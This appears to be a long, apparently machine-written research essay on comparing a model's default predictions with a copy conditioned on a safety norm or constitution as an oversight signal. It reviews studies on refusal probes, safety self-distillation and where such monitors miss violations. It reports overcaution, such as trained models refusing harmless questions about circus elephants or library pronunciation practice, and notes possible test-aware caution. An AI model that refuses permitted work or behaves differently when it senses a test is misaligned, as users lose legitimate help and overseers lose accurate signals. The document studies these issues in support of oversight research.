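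Whether a model will refuse can be settled early in its reasoning without showing in the text. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a probe, a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, to predict at the first reasoning token whether the model would eventually refuse. Across four models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, while a classifier given only the token did little better than guessing. The outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the reasoning. Comparing predictions uses more information than the chosen token but less than the activations, so its performance could lie anywhere between those of the two classifiers.

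In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. They had a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 continue its reasoning from different opening sentences. It almost always complied after "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", but refused in all 15 runs after "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". Neither opening contains a word like "Sure" or "Sorry". In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually during the reasoning.

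The decisive point can also come late. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) found that, in several poorly aligned reasoning models, a probe for refusal gave high scores during the reasoning but much lower ones at the last few reasoning tokens before the answer. A monitor that scored only the opening of the reasoning or of the answer could miss this drop.

### The signal depends on the prompt

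Unlike a verified solution to a mathematics problem, a safety prompt gives the teacher no knowledge that the student lacks. It helps only if it changes what the model does. Fu and colleagues measure this with the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests for which adding the prompt turns the model's answer from unsafe to safe. They had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate prompts that varied in features such as strength, length and framing, and chose three of them to compare in training. For Qwen3-0.6B the results were:

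| Safety prompt | Flip rate | Harmful answers after training | Harmless requests refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never comply with harmful prompts; refuse silently" | 11% | 73% | 0.3% |
| Says the request is harmful and asks for a one-sentence refusal | 71% | 11% | 25% |
| Says the request is harmful and rules out every alternative to refusal | 78% | 5% | 24% |

Before training, the model gave harmful answers to 83% of the same benchmark's requests, so training with the first prompt achieved little. Across this and two other models, flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. Within each model, a higher flip rate always went with less harm after training, which Fu and colleagues report as a rank correlation of −1.00. But with three prompts, a perfect ranking would occur by chance one time in six, and the other two models add little independent support because the prompts came in the same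 order in every model. Refusals of harmless requests also increased with the flip rate in the researchers' figures, although they write that refusals did not.

Only the first of the three prompts states a general rule and leaves the model to apply it. It is also much shorter and milder than the others, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Still, it most resembles the norms an overseer would want to use, and it had by far the lowest flip rate in every model. R1-Distill-1.5B gave harmful answers to 88% of requests without a prompt, and this rule changed only 9% of its answers from unsafe to safe. An overseer who used this rule would mostly be comparing two copies that both comply with harmful requests.

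An overseer can measure the flip rate before relying on a norm. This requires no training, only a set of test requests and a way to judge the answers. A low rate can also mean that the model already refuses most of the requests, because the rate counts only changes from unsafe to safe. A high rate doesn't guarantee a useful signal, because it is measured on answers that the prompted copy writes itself. The comparison instead uses that copy's predictions on the default answer, where an opening such as "Sure" may already have weakened the prompt's effect.

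### When training closes the gap

OPSA trains the student to reduce the divergence. If training succeeds completely, the student's predictions match the teacher's at every position the student can reach, so every answer scores zero. The student then breaks the norm exactly as often as the teacher does, but the score can no longer distinguish violations from other answers, so its AUROC is 0.5.

The same holds approximately when the divergence is small. Let D be the reverse divergence KL(p_0‖p_N), added up over an answer and averaged over the answers that the student writes. Let v_0 and v_N be the probabilities that the student's and the prompted copy's own answers violate the norm. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives

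|v_0 − v_N| ≤ √(D/2).

If D is 0.02 nats, the two violation rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. But both rates could be 1% or both could be 60%, so low divergence shows that the two copies agree, not that they comply. The same would be true if the teacher had a whole constitution in its context instead of a short safety prompt.

After OPSA, Qwen3-0.6B still gave harmful answers to 15.4% of requests on average over three benchmarks, down from 65.9%. R1-Distill-1.5B did so for 32.3%, down from 73.3%. A rough calculation suggests that the teacher, the safety-prompted copy, could also have given many of these answers, though the averages don't show how many. On one benchmark, R1-Distill-1.5B began with 88% harmful answers, and the chosen prompt changed the answers to 54% of requests from harmful to safe, which leaves about 34% harmful for the prompted copy. The trained student's rate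 was 25%, and comparing the two would miss any violations they share.

A model's predictions can remain far from the safety-prompted copy's without the model being much more dangerous than one whose predictions are closer. Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, a method that trains a model to imitate refusals it wrote under a safety prompt. On 500 answers from the original Qwen3-0.6B, the OPSA model's predictions were much closer to the safety-prompted copy's than the ThinkSafe model's were. ThinkSafe had still reduced harmful answers to 19.0%, compared with 15.4% for OPSA. This may be partly because the predictions were compared on the original model's answers, many of which neither trained model would now write.

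After training, an overseer could also add the safety prompt to the trained model and use that as the reference instead of the original prompted teacher. OPSA doesn't directly train the student's response to that prompt, so this comparison might still reveal differences. Fu and colleagues measured only the distance from the original prompted teacher. Their method trains the student to reduce that distance, so a low value afterwards is evidence that the training worked as intended, but only weak evidence that the model is safe.

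## What the largest differences consist of, and when they fade

A safety prompt changes a model's predictions at many points in an answer, including at words such as "approach" and "the" that have no obvious connection with harm. EOPSA, a later variant of OPSA, trains a model only on the tokens where the change seems to matter for safety. To choose those tokens, Liu and colleagues compared a model's default predictions with those of a safety-prompted copy, as OPSA does, and examined the largest differences.

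About 8% of the tokens accounted for more than 80% of the total KL divergence. The researchers classified these tokens by comparing the most probable next token in the two predictions. In 71.0% of cases, which accounted for 51.7% of the group's divergence, the change had no apparent bearing on safety. The other 29.0% accounted for 48.3%, so the average safety-related token had about 2.3 times the divergence of the average unrelated one.

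### Six classes of change

| Class | What changes between the default and the prompted prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot | A word that continues the task gives way to one that introduces an objection | "Then" → "But" |
| Intent | A word for doing the task gives way to one for assessing it | "make" → "check" |
| Risk | At least one of the two words belongs to the vocabulary of harm or refusal | "user" → "safety" |
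| Function | One grammatical word or punctuation mark replaces another | "on" → "or" |
| Consistent | The same word ranks first in both, with different probabilities | "want" → "want" |
| Other | One word specific to the task replaces another | "approach" → "handle" |

Liu and colleagues call the first three classes safety-critical and the last three neutral. All the examples except "make" → "check" come from a single answer to a request for a story whose main character rejects trans identities. EOPSA kept eight of the first 128 tokens of that answer and discarded the rest.

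Selecting by the size of the divergence could not have produced this result. The divergence was 3.94 for "approach" → "handle" and 1.31 for "want" → "want", but only 1.19 for "Then" → "But", so any threshold low enough to include that pivot would also include the other two. The largest value the researchers list, 11.25, is for "user" → "safety", in the default answer's sentence about needing to consider the ethical implications. The default answer was already becoming cautious there, so an overseer who treated the largest value as a violation would have picked the wrong sentence.

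### Building the word lists

Asking a language model to classify every token during training would be slow, so Liu and colleagues prepare lists of words in advance. The untrained model answers a separate set of harmful requests, and a program keeps the 16 positions with the highest divergence in each answer. A judge such as GPT-4o then sorts each pair of top tokens using written definitions of the pivot, intent, risk and function classes. The sorted words become the lists, and the judge then removes any that depend on a particular request. For Qwen models, the pivot list includes "but", "however" and "wait", and the risk list includes "crime" and "refuse". During training, a program looks up each pair and assigns the first class that fits. Pairs that match no list go into "other".

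The lists don't distinguish between uses of the same word. A change to "but" can count as a pivot whether the word begins an objection ("But this is illegal") or continues the instructions ("But first, unplug the alarm"). A pair also counts as risk whichever of the two predictions the risk word came from, so the class doesn't show whether the prompt made the text more or less cautious. One published example of a pivot, "maybe" → "but", conflicts with the published rules, because "maybe" is on the Qwen pivot list and the rules exclude pairs whose default word is on that list.

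Three people sorted 600 high-divergence pairs using the same definitions as the program, without seeing its labels. The program's labels matched their majority on whether a pair was safety-critical in 95.1% of cases, so the lists fit the definitions well. But the annotators judged only pairs of words, and nobody judged whether the default text broke a rule.

### What training on the selected tokens achieved

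On Qwen3-1.7B, EOPSA trained on about seven tokens per answer, compared with 654 for a version that trained on every token. EOPSA raised the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely, averaged over four benchmarks, from 54.4% to 91.2%. The share reached 83.5% with training on every token and 88.7% with OPSA. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.2% to 6.2% with EOPSA, compared with 10.6% for OPSA.

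EOPSA also limits the length of the answers it trains on, which accounts for part of the improvement. A more controlled comparison fixed the length at 128 tokens and trained on roughly 2% of them, chosen in three ways. Random tokens gave 80.4% safe answers, the tokens with the highest divergence gave 85.3%, and the word lists gave 90.0%. Choosing tokens by divergence therefore worked better than choosing them at random, and using information about which words had changed added about as much again. On one of the four benchmarks, however, the highest-divergence tokens did slightly better than the word lists.

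Liu and colleagues also trained the model on each class alone:

| Class used for training | Tokens per answer | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot | 0.33 | 78.0% |
| Intent | 0.45 | 89.3% |
| Risk | 1.14 | 83.9% |
| Function | 1.79 | 75.6% |
| Other | 7.13 | 79.1% |
| Consistent | 115.17 | 79.3% |

The safety-critical classes raised the rate more per token, which is the researchers' main point. But every neutral class also raised it by more than 20 percentage points, and function words did almost as well as pivots. This is probably because the class depends only on the top word in each prediction, while training uses the whole distribution, which may differ in ways related to safety even when the change in the top word is not. For example, at a position labelled "on" → "or", the safety prompt may also have raised the probability of "However" as the third or fourth most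 likely word.

### The 71% as a guide to false alarms

If an overseer flagged the 8% of tokens with the highest divergence, a 1,000-token answer would get 80 flags. Roughly 57 of them would fall on changes with no visible connection to safety, and a person reading the flags would have to disregard those.

Liu and colleagues classified changes of wording without checking whether the default text complied with the norm, so the 71% isn't a false-alarm rate. It can include correct warnings about the answer, such as a flag on "want" in the middle of instructions for a burglary, and the other 29% can include false alarms, such as a flag on "user" → "safety" in a cautious sentence. As with OPSA, the safety prompt also described the request as harmful, so the figure doesn't cover ordinary requests.

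The share of divergence on safety-critical tokens can also change as a model is trained. If these tokens carry 48.3% of the divergence in a group that holds about 80% of the total, they carry about 39% of all divergence. During EOPSA's training, their share averaged only 7.3%. This may be because training removes safety-critical differences first and leaves the stylistic ones. Someone overseeing a model with good safety training might then find that nearly all the remaining divergence is stylistic.

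### Function words in *Imprinting*

EOPSA's filter treats a change from one grammatical word to another as noise. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this, although it defines divergence differently. Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B in opposite directions on 22 scenarios, so that one tends to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other tends to avoid it. Both versions then answered ordinary science and knowledge questions. A token in an answer is a divergence token if the version that wrote it ranks it first and the other version ranks a different token first. This yes-or-no test doesn't measure the size of a difference, and it compares two sets of weights instead of one model with and without a norm. EOPSA's "consistent" class, the largest in its training, cannot occur under this definition.

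About 2% of tokens met the test for divergence. In the harm-avoiding version's answers, 50.4% of these divergence tokens were function words such as "the" and "is". In the harm-accepting version's answers, 53.2% were content words. The forty most frequent divergence tokens for each version included no word related to harm or safety.

These tokens nevertheless accounted for part of the difference in behaviour. Tang and Yen trained smaller models on correct answers from each version and tested them on scenarios in which a business goal conflicts with people's safety. Models trained on the harm-avoiding version's answers avoided harm more often, by 27.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 23.5 for Granite-4.1-8B. Leaving the divergence tokens out of training reduced these gaps to 19.6 and 9.5 points, while leaving out the same number of other tokens produced gaps of 27.1 and 26.1 points.

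In another experiment, the smaller models wrote their own answers and the large versions only scored the tokens, which is closer to an overseer's situation. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of cases after training with the harm-accepting scorer and in 35.8% after training with the harm-avoiding one.

EOPSA's lists would discard many of the tokens Tang and Yen identified, since a change from "a" to "the" belongs to the function class. The lists may still work on harmful requests, where refusals have a recognisable vocabulary. But Tang and Yen's result agrees with the gain EOPSA obtained from function words alone, and both suggest that a word's grammatical role is a poor test of whether the difference behind it matters for safety. "The" in a correct chemistry answer violates no norm, though, so flagging it would give an overseer a false alarm about the text, even if the flag reflected something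 true about the model.

### The teacher rescue rate

The norm-conditioned copy reads everything the default model has written so far, which may already include part of a violation. Liu and colleagues measured how often the copy could still make the answer safe. The default model writes the first t tokens of its answer to a harmful request, the safety-prompted copy writes the rest, and a judging model classifies the combined text as safe or unsafe. The share classified as safe, called the teacher rescue rate, falls steeply as t increases.

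The researchers use the rate to set the maximum length of training answers. They choose the longest of 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens at which the rate is at least 75%. Training began with a limit of 128 tokens, so the rate must have been below 75% at both 256 and 1,024. At step 50 the limit rose to 1,024, so at least 75% of texts then passed even after 1,024 tokens from the model in training.

The prompted copy was frozen throughout, so the improvement came from the text it had to continue. The rescue rate therefore depends on the default model as well as the prompted copy. When t is zero, the prompted copy writes the whole answer, so the rate is that copy's own rate of safe answers. Once the default model has finished its answer, the rate is the default model's. If the prompted copy is the safer of the two, the rate must fall somewhere between these two points, so the informative result is how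 early it falls.

A rescue can also fail in two ways. Suppose the default has already given three steps for making a weapon. If the prompted copy breaks off and refuses, the judge may still find the text unsafe because of those steps, but the two predictions would differ sharply at the point of refusal. If the prompted copy instead continues with the fourth step, the two predictions may be almost the same. Both count as failures in the rescue rate, although a monitor comparing the predictions could detect only the first.

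Pinsker's inequality, which limited the difference in violation rates over whole answers, also applies from any prefix onwards. If the prompted copy ends with a safe text with probability r_N and the default with probability r_0, the average reverse divergence over the rest of the answer, D, satisfies

D ≥ 2(r_N − r_0)².

If the prompted copy would reach a safe text 80% of the time and the default 10%, D is at least 0.98 nats. If the prompted copy's chance falls to 15%, the minimum drops to 0.005 nats. The actual divergence could still be large because of differences in style, but the difference in safety no longer guarantees it. The warning may therefore be weakest once a violation is well under way. Liu and colleagues report how often the copy rescues an answer after different amounts of text, but not the divergence at those points, so their result supports this argument only indirectly.

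### Does the divergence itself fade?

The decay that Fu and colleagues found also occurs with prompts unrelated to safety. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (Marklová, Milička and colleagues, 2026) measured how a prompt's effect fades over the course of a poem. Llama-3.1-8B wrote poems about 1,089 animals and groups of animals, then scored every token again under a prompt to rate the poem rather than write one. On the paper's fitted curve, the average gap between the written token's two probabilities fell from about 0.041 at the 10th token to 0.020 at the 100th. A reworded request for a poem, used as a control, produced a much smaller gap. In Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, two of the five models tested, the larger gap did not converge with the control, so a prompt's effect can also persist.

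The differences may fade because the models compute each prediction with attention, which takes weighted averages over the preceding tokens. The prompt has a fixed length while the answer grows. If attention were spread evenly, a 50-token norm would receive half of it after 50 tokens of answer and less than 5% after 1,000.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested the effect on small models by placing two different prompts before the same passage and comparing the internal activations. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens and α is between about 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, the difference after 1,000 tokens is about a quarter of its size after 100. Artificially increasing attention to the prompt stopped or reversed the decline, which is good evidence that diluted attention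 is a cause. Xiang also proves that the difference must eventually vanish under certain conditions, but the bound is too loose to be informative at the lengths tested. The shared passages came from Wikipedia and were unrelated to the prompts. A safety rule stays relevant throughout a harmful answer, so its influence may fade more slowly.

Studies of problem-solving show a similar loss of influence. In *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026), a stronger model's lead in accuracy over a weaker one fell from 48.5 percentage points, when both started from the problem, to 9.9 when the weaker model had already written 90% of the solution. *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a larger drop. A copy of the student model with extra information predicted the next token of a reference answer about 80% of the time when it read that answer, but only 3.0% and 6.5%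 of the time in two tests where it read the student's text. These figures exaggerate the loss, because a sensible continuation of a different text need not match the reference at the same position.

Divergence can also fall while errors remain. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained small models to match larger ones on mathematics problems the small models often failed. Divergence fell during training, but accuracy also fell in all eight configurations they counted. They suggest that after a wrong step the larger model tends to continue the error, so matching it reinforces the mistake. They describe part of their evidence as consistent with this explanation rather than direct, and the main test had only 30 problems.

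In safety, the clearest sign that models continue what they have begun is how they respond when given the opening of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues found that as they supplied more harmful tokens, aligned models went from almost never completing the answer harmfully to doing so more than half the time. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation in which ordinary safety training has little effect on later tokens because they are easy to predict once the text has a clear direction. These results concern safety behaviour learned in training, and a prompt that remains in the context might have more influence.

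Training can reduce the fading. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn to refusal, it diverged more from the base model at later tokens, and some attacks became less effective. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, training the stronger model on the weaker model's unfinished solutions brought its lead back up from 9.9 to 35.2 points. An overseer could similarly train the norm-conditioned copy to interrupt a violation. But the two copies would then have different weights, so the difference between their predictions would no longer be due to the norm alone.

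## A whole constitution as the reference: does the conditioned prediction represent the norm?

Unlike the safety prompts in OPSA, a constitution leaves the model to judge whether a request is harmful. An overseer who uses a constitution as the reference has to assume that the model applies it roughly as its authors would. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. It reports that Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, gave shorter and less varied answers and refused more often with a safety constitution in its context.

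The constitution doesn't call for that. It describes three situations. If an answer would enable serious harm, the model should refuse, explain the risk and suggest a safe alternative. If the request is safe but the situation hides a risk, the model should warn the user and then help. If there is no risk, it should answer fully and directly. A model that applied this text perfectly would treat harmless requests exactly as before.

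Wen and colleagues then used self-distillation to train the model towards the copy that had the constitution in context, minimising KL(p_0‖p_N). These are some of the results:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VLSBench, safety | 68.63 | 99.46 |
| BeaverTails-V, safety win rate | 50.00 | 64.52 |
| BeaverTails-V, helpfulness win rate | 50.00 | 25.00 |
| MSS-Bench, effectiveness | 91.28 | 91.94 |
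| VLGuard, safe compliance | 94.98 | 96.59 |

Win rates come from head-to-head comparisons with the original model, so the original scores 50 by definition. Every request in VLSBench carries some risk, and its judge counts a plain refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would score 100. The jump to 99.46 is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to tell risky requests from safe ones. The helpfulness judge is instructed to pick a winner only when both answers are harmless, so the fall to 25 suggests that answers became worse even where the original model's answer was harmless.

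Coarser measures did not detect this. MSS-Bench counts a refusal as ineffective if it offers nothing else, but the trained model's refusals usually included a reason and some suggestions.

### The elephant question

In one published example, a user asks about the training of circus elephants. The original model calls the techniques "inherently abusive" and then describes them, including hitting, restraint, shock collars, and rewards, which it says trainers rarely use. The trained model declines to help, says that circus training relies on force, fear and confinement, and offers to suggest sanctuaries instead. This refusal is only indirect evidence of what the constitution-conditioned copy would have preferred, because it comes from the model trained towards that copy.

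If the copy did prefer a refusal, the divergence would probably be high at the start of the original answer, and an overseer would see a flag there. But the original answer arguably fits the constitution better. The version shown with the example counts pain to animals as harm, so the topic is relevant. Still, a description that condemns the methods it lists hardly helps anyone to abuse an elephant, and the constitution prescribes a warning followed by information for manageable risks. The refusal wrongly applies the procedure for high-risk requests, which includes an explanation and a safe alternative. This is over-reading, in which the model applies a norm more widely or more strictly than its text requires.

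In another example, a picture shows an anarchy symbol and the user asks whether the object could promote illegal drug use. The original model answers "No" and explains what the symbol means. The trained model writes "No, I can't help with that" and then explains that the symbol has nothing to do with drugs. Both replies begin with "No", so a comparison of predictions might show little difference at that word and a large difference just after it, even though the original answer was correct.

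### A narrow reference makes everything else look wrong

Less varied answers can raise the divergence even when no rule is involved. Suppose the default model has five equally good ways to begin an answer and gives each a probability of 0.2. With the constitution in context, the model gives one of them 0.96 and the other four 0.01 each. KL(p_0‖p_N) is then about 2.08 nats, nearly twice the 1.08 in the example of the neighbour's door, where the norm forbade the default's most likely opening. KL(p_N‖p_0) is about 1.39. KL(p_0‖p_N) is therefore more sensitive to a mere loss of variety in the reference, as well as to forbidden words.

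An overseer could detect the narrowing by comparing the entropy of the two predictions, which measures how widely each spreads its probability. In this example, entropy drops from 1.61 to 0.22 nats. But it also drops when a model rightly concentrates its probability on refusing to explain how to build a bomb, so the overseer can't tell from the drop alone which kind of narrowing has occurred.

Wen and colleagues tried to preserve variety by adding the forward divergence, KL(p_N‖p_0), at positions where the reference was uncertain. The helpfulness win rate recovered to 45.86, but VLSBench safety was 68.50, no better than before any training.

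### How pressure for safety could reduce detail

Wen and colleagues explain the loss with a geometric model. They treat an answer as a point with two coordinates, y^H for expressiveness (roughly, how full and varied it is) and y^S for how far it goes towards a safety violation. Given a request x and a constitution c, the reference assigns the answer a probability

P(y | x, c) ∝ exp(−[αE(y | x) + βU(y | x, c)]).

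E is low for answers the model would ordinarily give, and U is low for answers the constitution permits. α and β are their weights. The main part of U is a penalty that starts once y^S passes a limit and grows with the square of the excess. Training pushes answers towards lower values of the sum in the brackets.

If the two directions were at right angles, a push away from violations would leave expressiveness alone. Wen and colleagues assume that they are not, and write ρ for the cosine of the angle between them. When the safety penalty dominates, the push along the expressiveness coordinate is approximately

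v^H ≈ [ρβη / (1 − ρ²)] × max(0, y^S − y^S_limit),

where η is the strength of the penalty. With a negative ρ, an answer past the limit loses expressiveness as it becomes safer. At ρ = −0.5, it loses half a unit of expressiveness for every unit by which the violation shrinks. Wen and colleagues call this geometric leakage. They contrast it with training on worked solutions in mathematics, where the extra context supplies a target to approach and not just a boundary to avoid.

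The derivation shows how such a spillover could happen, but Wen and colleagues assume a negative ρ and don't estimate it from a model. The derivation also doesn't explain why the answer about the anarchy symbol got worse. That answer was safe, and when an answer is within the limit, the last factor is zero and the penalty exerts no push on it. The model may misjudge where the limit lies, or habits learned on risky requests may carry over to safe ones.

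Their experiments are more convincing about where the problem comes from. The trained models' answers shared few words with the material added to the reference's context (an overlap of at most 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the models were not just reciting it. Removing the constitution from 15% of the safety examples raised the helpfulness win rate only from 21.38 to 22.24. Replacing the reference copy while keeping the same data raised it to 81.29.

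### The same constitution, a different reference

Wen and colleagues propose a method called COPSD, which replaces the reference copy. Before distillation, they fine-tune the new copy with the constitution in its context. For general requests, the examples are the model's own answers, so the copy learns that a constitution need not change its reply. For safety requests, the examples come from larger models. A judge selects answers that are both safe and effective, the small model rewrites them in its own style, and the researchers sample them to match its usual length.

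COPSD raised the safety win rate on BeaverTails-V to 77.76, above the 65.70 that the unrepaired copy gave on the same data. Other safety scores fell, including VLGuard's, from 92.60 to 81.10. Extending the fine-tuning from two passes through the data to five lowered COPSD's BeaverTails-V safety win rate from 77.76 to 55.69.

The constitution played the same role in both runs, but the two copies led to very different models. A norm-conditioned prediction therefore depends on the particular model as well as the norm, and another model, or the same model after more training, might predict something different from the same norm. An overseer who adopted the repaired copy as a better reference would again be comparing two sets of weights.

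The repaired reading is not always right, either. When asked about the anarchy symbol, the COPSD model misidentifies it as a printed sticker, does not rule out that it is a drug, and gives the poison control number. Wen and colleagues praise this answer as practical and focused, although the original model had identified the symbol and answered the question.

### Written policies and harmless requests

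The elephant refusal came from a trained model. PolicyAlign also includes a more direct test, in which Wu and colleagues evaluated models with the written policy placed in their context. One of their benchmarks, XSTest, measures how often a model fully complies with harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Model | No policy | Policy in context | After distillation, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.0% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
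| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.4% | 85.2% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.4% | 82.4% | 90.4% |

With the policy in context, the Llama model stopped complying fully with at least 23 of every 100 harmless requests. Its default response to those requests was better, so a monitor that flagged the difference would have raised a false alarm. Even with the policy, 22.7% of the WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded. The model applied the policy too strictly to some requests and too loosely to others, and a higher alarm threshold would help only with the overly strict cases.

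After distillation, the models complied with harmless requests more often than the policy-prompted originals did. Wu and colleagues trained them for only 50 steps, and the reference was a moving average of the student's own weights. Either the short training or the changing reference could have limited the damage. Compliance is a coarse measure, though, so the comparison with Wen and colleagues' results is imperfect. Wen and colleagues' distilled model also complied more often on VLGuard, but it lost three out of four comparisons on helpfulness.

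Wu and colleagues note that their experiments assume a clear and usable policy, whereas real policies may be long, ambiguous or partly overlapping. The over-reading in the table occurred under these favourable conditions.

### When the principles leave the answer open

Often the principles don't favour one answer over another, so there is no correct reading for a model to miss. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, estimated how common this is. They used PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, two public datasets in which people had compared pairs of chatbot responses. For each pair, GPT-4o judged which response better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", or whether the principle favoured neither.

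There is consensus if at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other. There is conflict if two principles favour different responses, and indifference if no principle favours either.

| Dataset | Consensus | Conflict | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 50.7% | 16.3% | 33.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 39.1% | 13.5% | 47.4% |

The principles therefore left the choice open in about half of the pairs in one dataset and three-fifths in the other. These shares depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even deciding whether a response rejects cruelty takes some discretion. The shares also describe pairs of complete responses, so they aren't rates for individual words. But they are a reasonable guide to how often a constitution determines what a model should write.

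Consensus among the principles is the most promising case for an overseer, since a large divergence can then be a correct warning. But consensus only ranks two responses. In one of Buyl and colleagues' illustrations, the principles favour "911" over "You should call the emergency telephone number". The longer reply is less useful but breaks no rule, so a model's giving it by default is more a reason to improve the model than to raise an alarm. Human judgments can also differ from the consensus. In HH-RLHF, annotators chose the response that the consensus opposed in 28.9% of the cases it covered. Some of those choices may have been careless, while in other cases GPT-4o may have interpreted the principles differently from most people.

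When two principles conflict, the divergence mostly shows which one the model puts first. "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful reply to someone with a headache, but "See a doctor" better fits a principle about referring people to experts. If the default suggests aspirin and the constitution-conditioned copy suggests a doctor, the model has ranked referral above helpfulness, though the constitution may not. Other models may rank them differently. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each prevailed in such conflicts, then compared the rankings. On HH-RLHF, DeepSeek-V3 and the human annotators disagreed on the order of 52.8% of the pairs of principles, roughly what a random ranking would produce. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure was about 35%. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may rank principles differently, but the conditioned prediction would still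 depend on the model's own ranking.

Where the principles are indifferent, any divergence is a side effect of the text, such as a change of tone, unless the person who judged the principles irrelevant was mistaken. Both datasets concentrate on safety, and indifference is probably more common with ordinary requests, such as for recipes or help with spreadsheets. Writing more principles is only a partial remedy because, as Buyl and colleagues point out, it reduces indifference but probably also creates conflicts.

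Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to argue that a longer list of principles can't remove the need for judgement. Even a clear principle may leave open which facts matter, how broadly it applies and what outweighs it. In one of Wen and colleagues' cases, for example, a user in a library writes that they need to practise English pronunciation "here" and asks for advice. The original model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gives nine tips and doesn't mention the library. The COPSD model refuses to explain how to practise in a shared space and then suggests ways to practise privately. Wen and colleagues regard the second answer as better. The constitution tells the model to warn about risks that the user has overlooked, but we can't tell from its text whether practising aloud in a library is such a risk.

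Razeghi also argues that a model's judgement shows in the answers it writes itself, so an audit that uses only fixed texts can miss it. The default answer is a fixed text for the norm-conditioned copy, so before trusting the flags, an overseer could let that copy answer a range of requests freely and read the results. A copy that refuses the elephant question will probably object to good default answers on similar topics.

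### Controls for the wording, the length and the content

The copy's answers show how it interprets the norm, but not how much of the divergence at a given word comes from the norm's content. To find that out, an overseer can rerun the comparison with other texts in place of the norm.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* includes a one-word control that is a good example to follow. The paper measures how much a model's predictions change when the chat format marks a passage as the model's own message instead of the user's. Changing an ordinary word in the framing sentence had a median of 8% of that effect in models that could recognise their own messages, and 81% in models that neither recognised their messages nor marked them internally. Measuring only the raw divergence would have missed that an irrelevant word could change the predictions almost as much.

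For a norm, the controls could look like this:

| Text placed in the context | Expected result if the divergence reflects what the norm requires |
|---|---|
| The same norm in other words | The same words in the answer stand out |
| A neutral passage of equal length | Little divergence at those words |
| An unrelated rule of equal length | Little divergence at those words |
| The norm reversed | The log-ratios change sign |
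| One principle at a time | The words stand out under the principle that governs them |

The neutral passage controls for the effect of adding any text, and the unrelated rule also controls for the effect of adding any rule. Suppose the divergence at some word is 0.60 nats with the norm, 0.45 with an unrelated rule and 0.15 with a neutral passage. The norm has four times the effect of the passage, but the unrelated rule already has three times the effect, so most of the difference comes from the presence of a rule, whatever it is about. The study of the models' "self" similarly separates what is special about the model's own messages from what any change of speaker would cause.

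That study takes the median divergence over the positions in each passage. A median suits a question about a whole message, but it would hide the peaks an overseer is looking for, so the control has to apply to each position separately. With 32 neutral passages, one could flag only the positions where the norm has a larger effect than all 32. Even if the norm were no different from the passages, it would have the largest effect by chance at one position in 33, or about 30 times in an answer of 1,000 tokens.

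Rewording the norm helps guard against results that depend on its exact phrasing. It does little to catch over-reading, because a model that refuses the elephant question under one version of a constitution may refuse it under all of them. Over-reading can be detected with requests that people have already judged harmless, such as those in XSTest. Large divergences on the default answers to these requests give an estimate of the false alarms. This requires labelling the requests, but not every answer.

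Reversal is a stronger test of content, but it can fail for reasons unrelated to the norm. A safety-trained model may respond to "always help people enter property that isn't theirs" as it would to an attack, by becoming more cautious. The norm and its opposite would then both make "Sure" less likely. A milder reversal, such as a rule that permits what the original forbids, might avoid this. *ATLAS* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses related controls in a study of small models' internal activations. It compares an informative constitution with a random control, and also compares matched, swapped and missing constitutions. Only the design is useful here, because the study doesn't test whether a model's default output breaks a rule.

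Conditioning on each principle separately can reveal a conflict that doesn't show up with the full constitution. In the earlier prognosis example, honesty alone might give a blunt word a log-ratio of +1.5 and kindness alone −1.4, while the two together leave it close to zero. The separate effects need not add up in this way, because the presence of other principles may change the effect of each one. Removing one principle at a time from the full text would test whether it does.

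A constitution may also lead a model to behave as if it is being tested, and most of these controls would not remove that effect. If the model is more careful during tests, the norm-conditioned prediction will include that extra care as well as the effect of the rules. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested for this. An overseer could do so with a text of equal length that announces an evaluation but states no rules. If that text also makes the model refuse the elephant question, the constitution's statements about animals have little to do with the refusal.

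## Instruction failures: asking which input words drove the wrong token

Swapping a constitution for other texts can show that its content affects a particular word in an answer, but not which of its sentences is responsible. Attribution methods score the input tokens to estimate which ones are responsible. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied one such method to the mistakes of small language models on standard tests, including a test of whether models follow written instructions.

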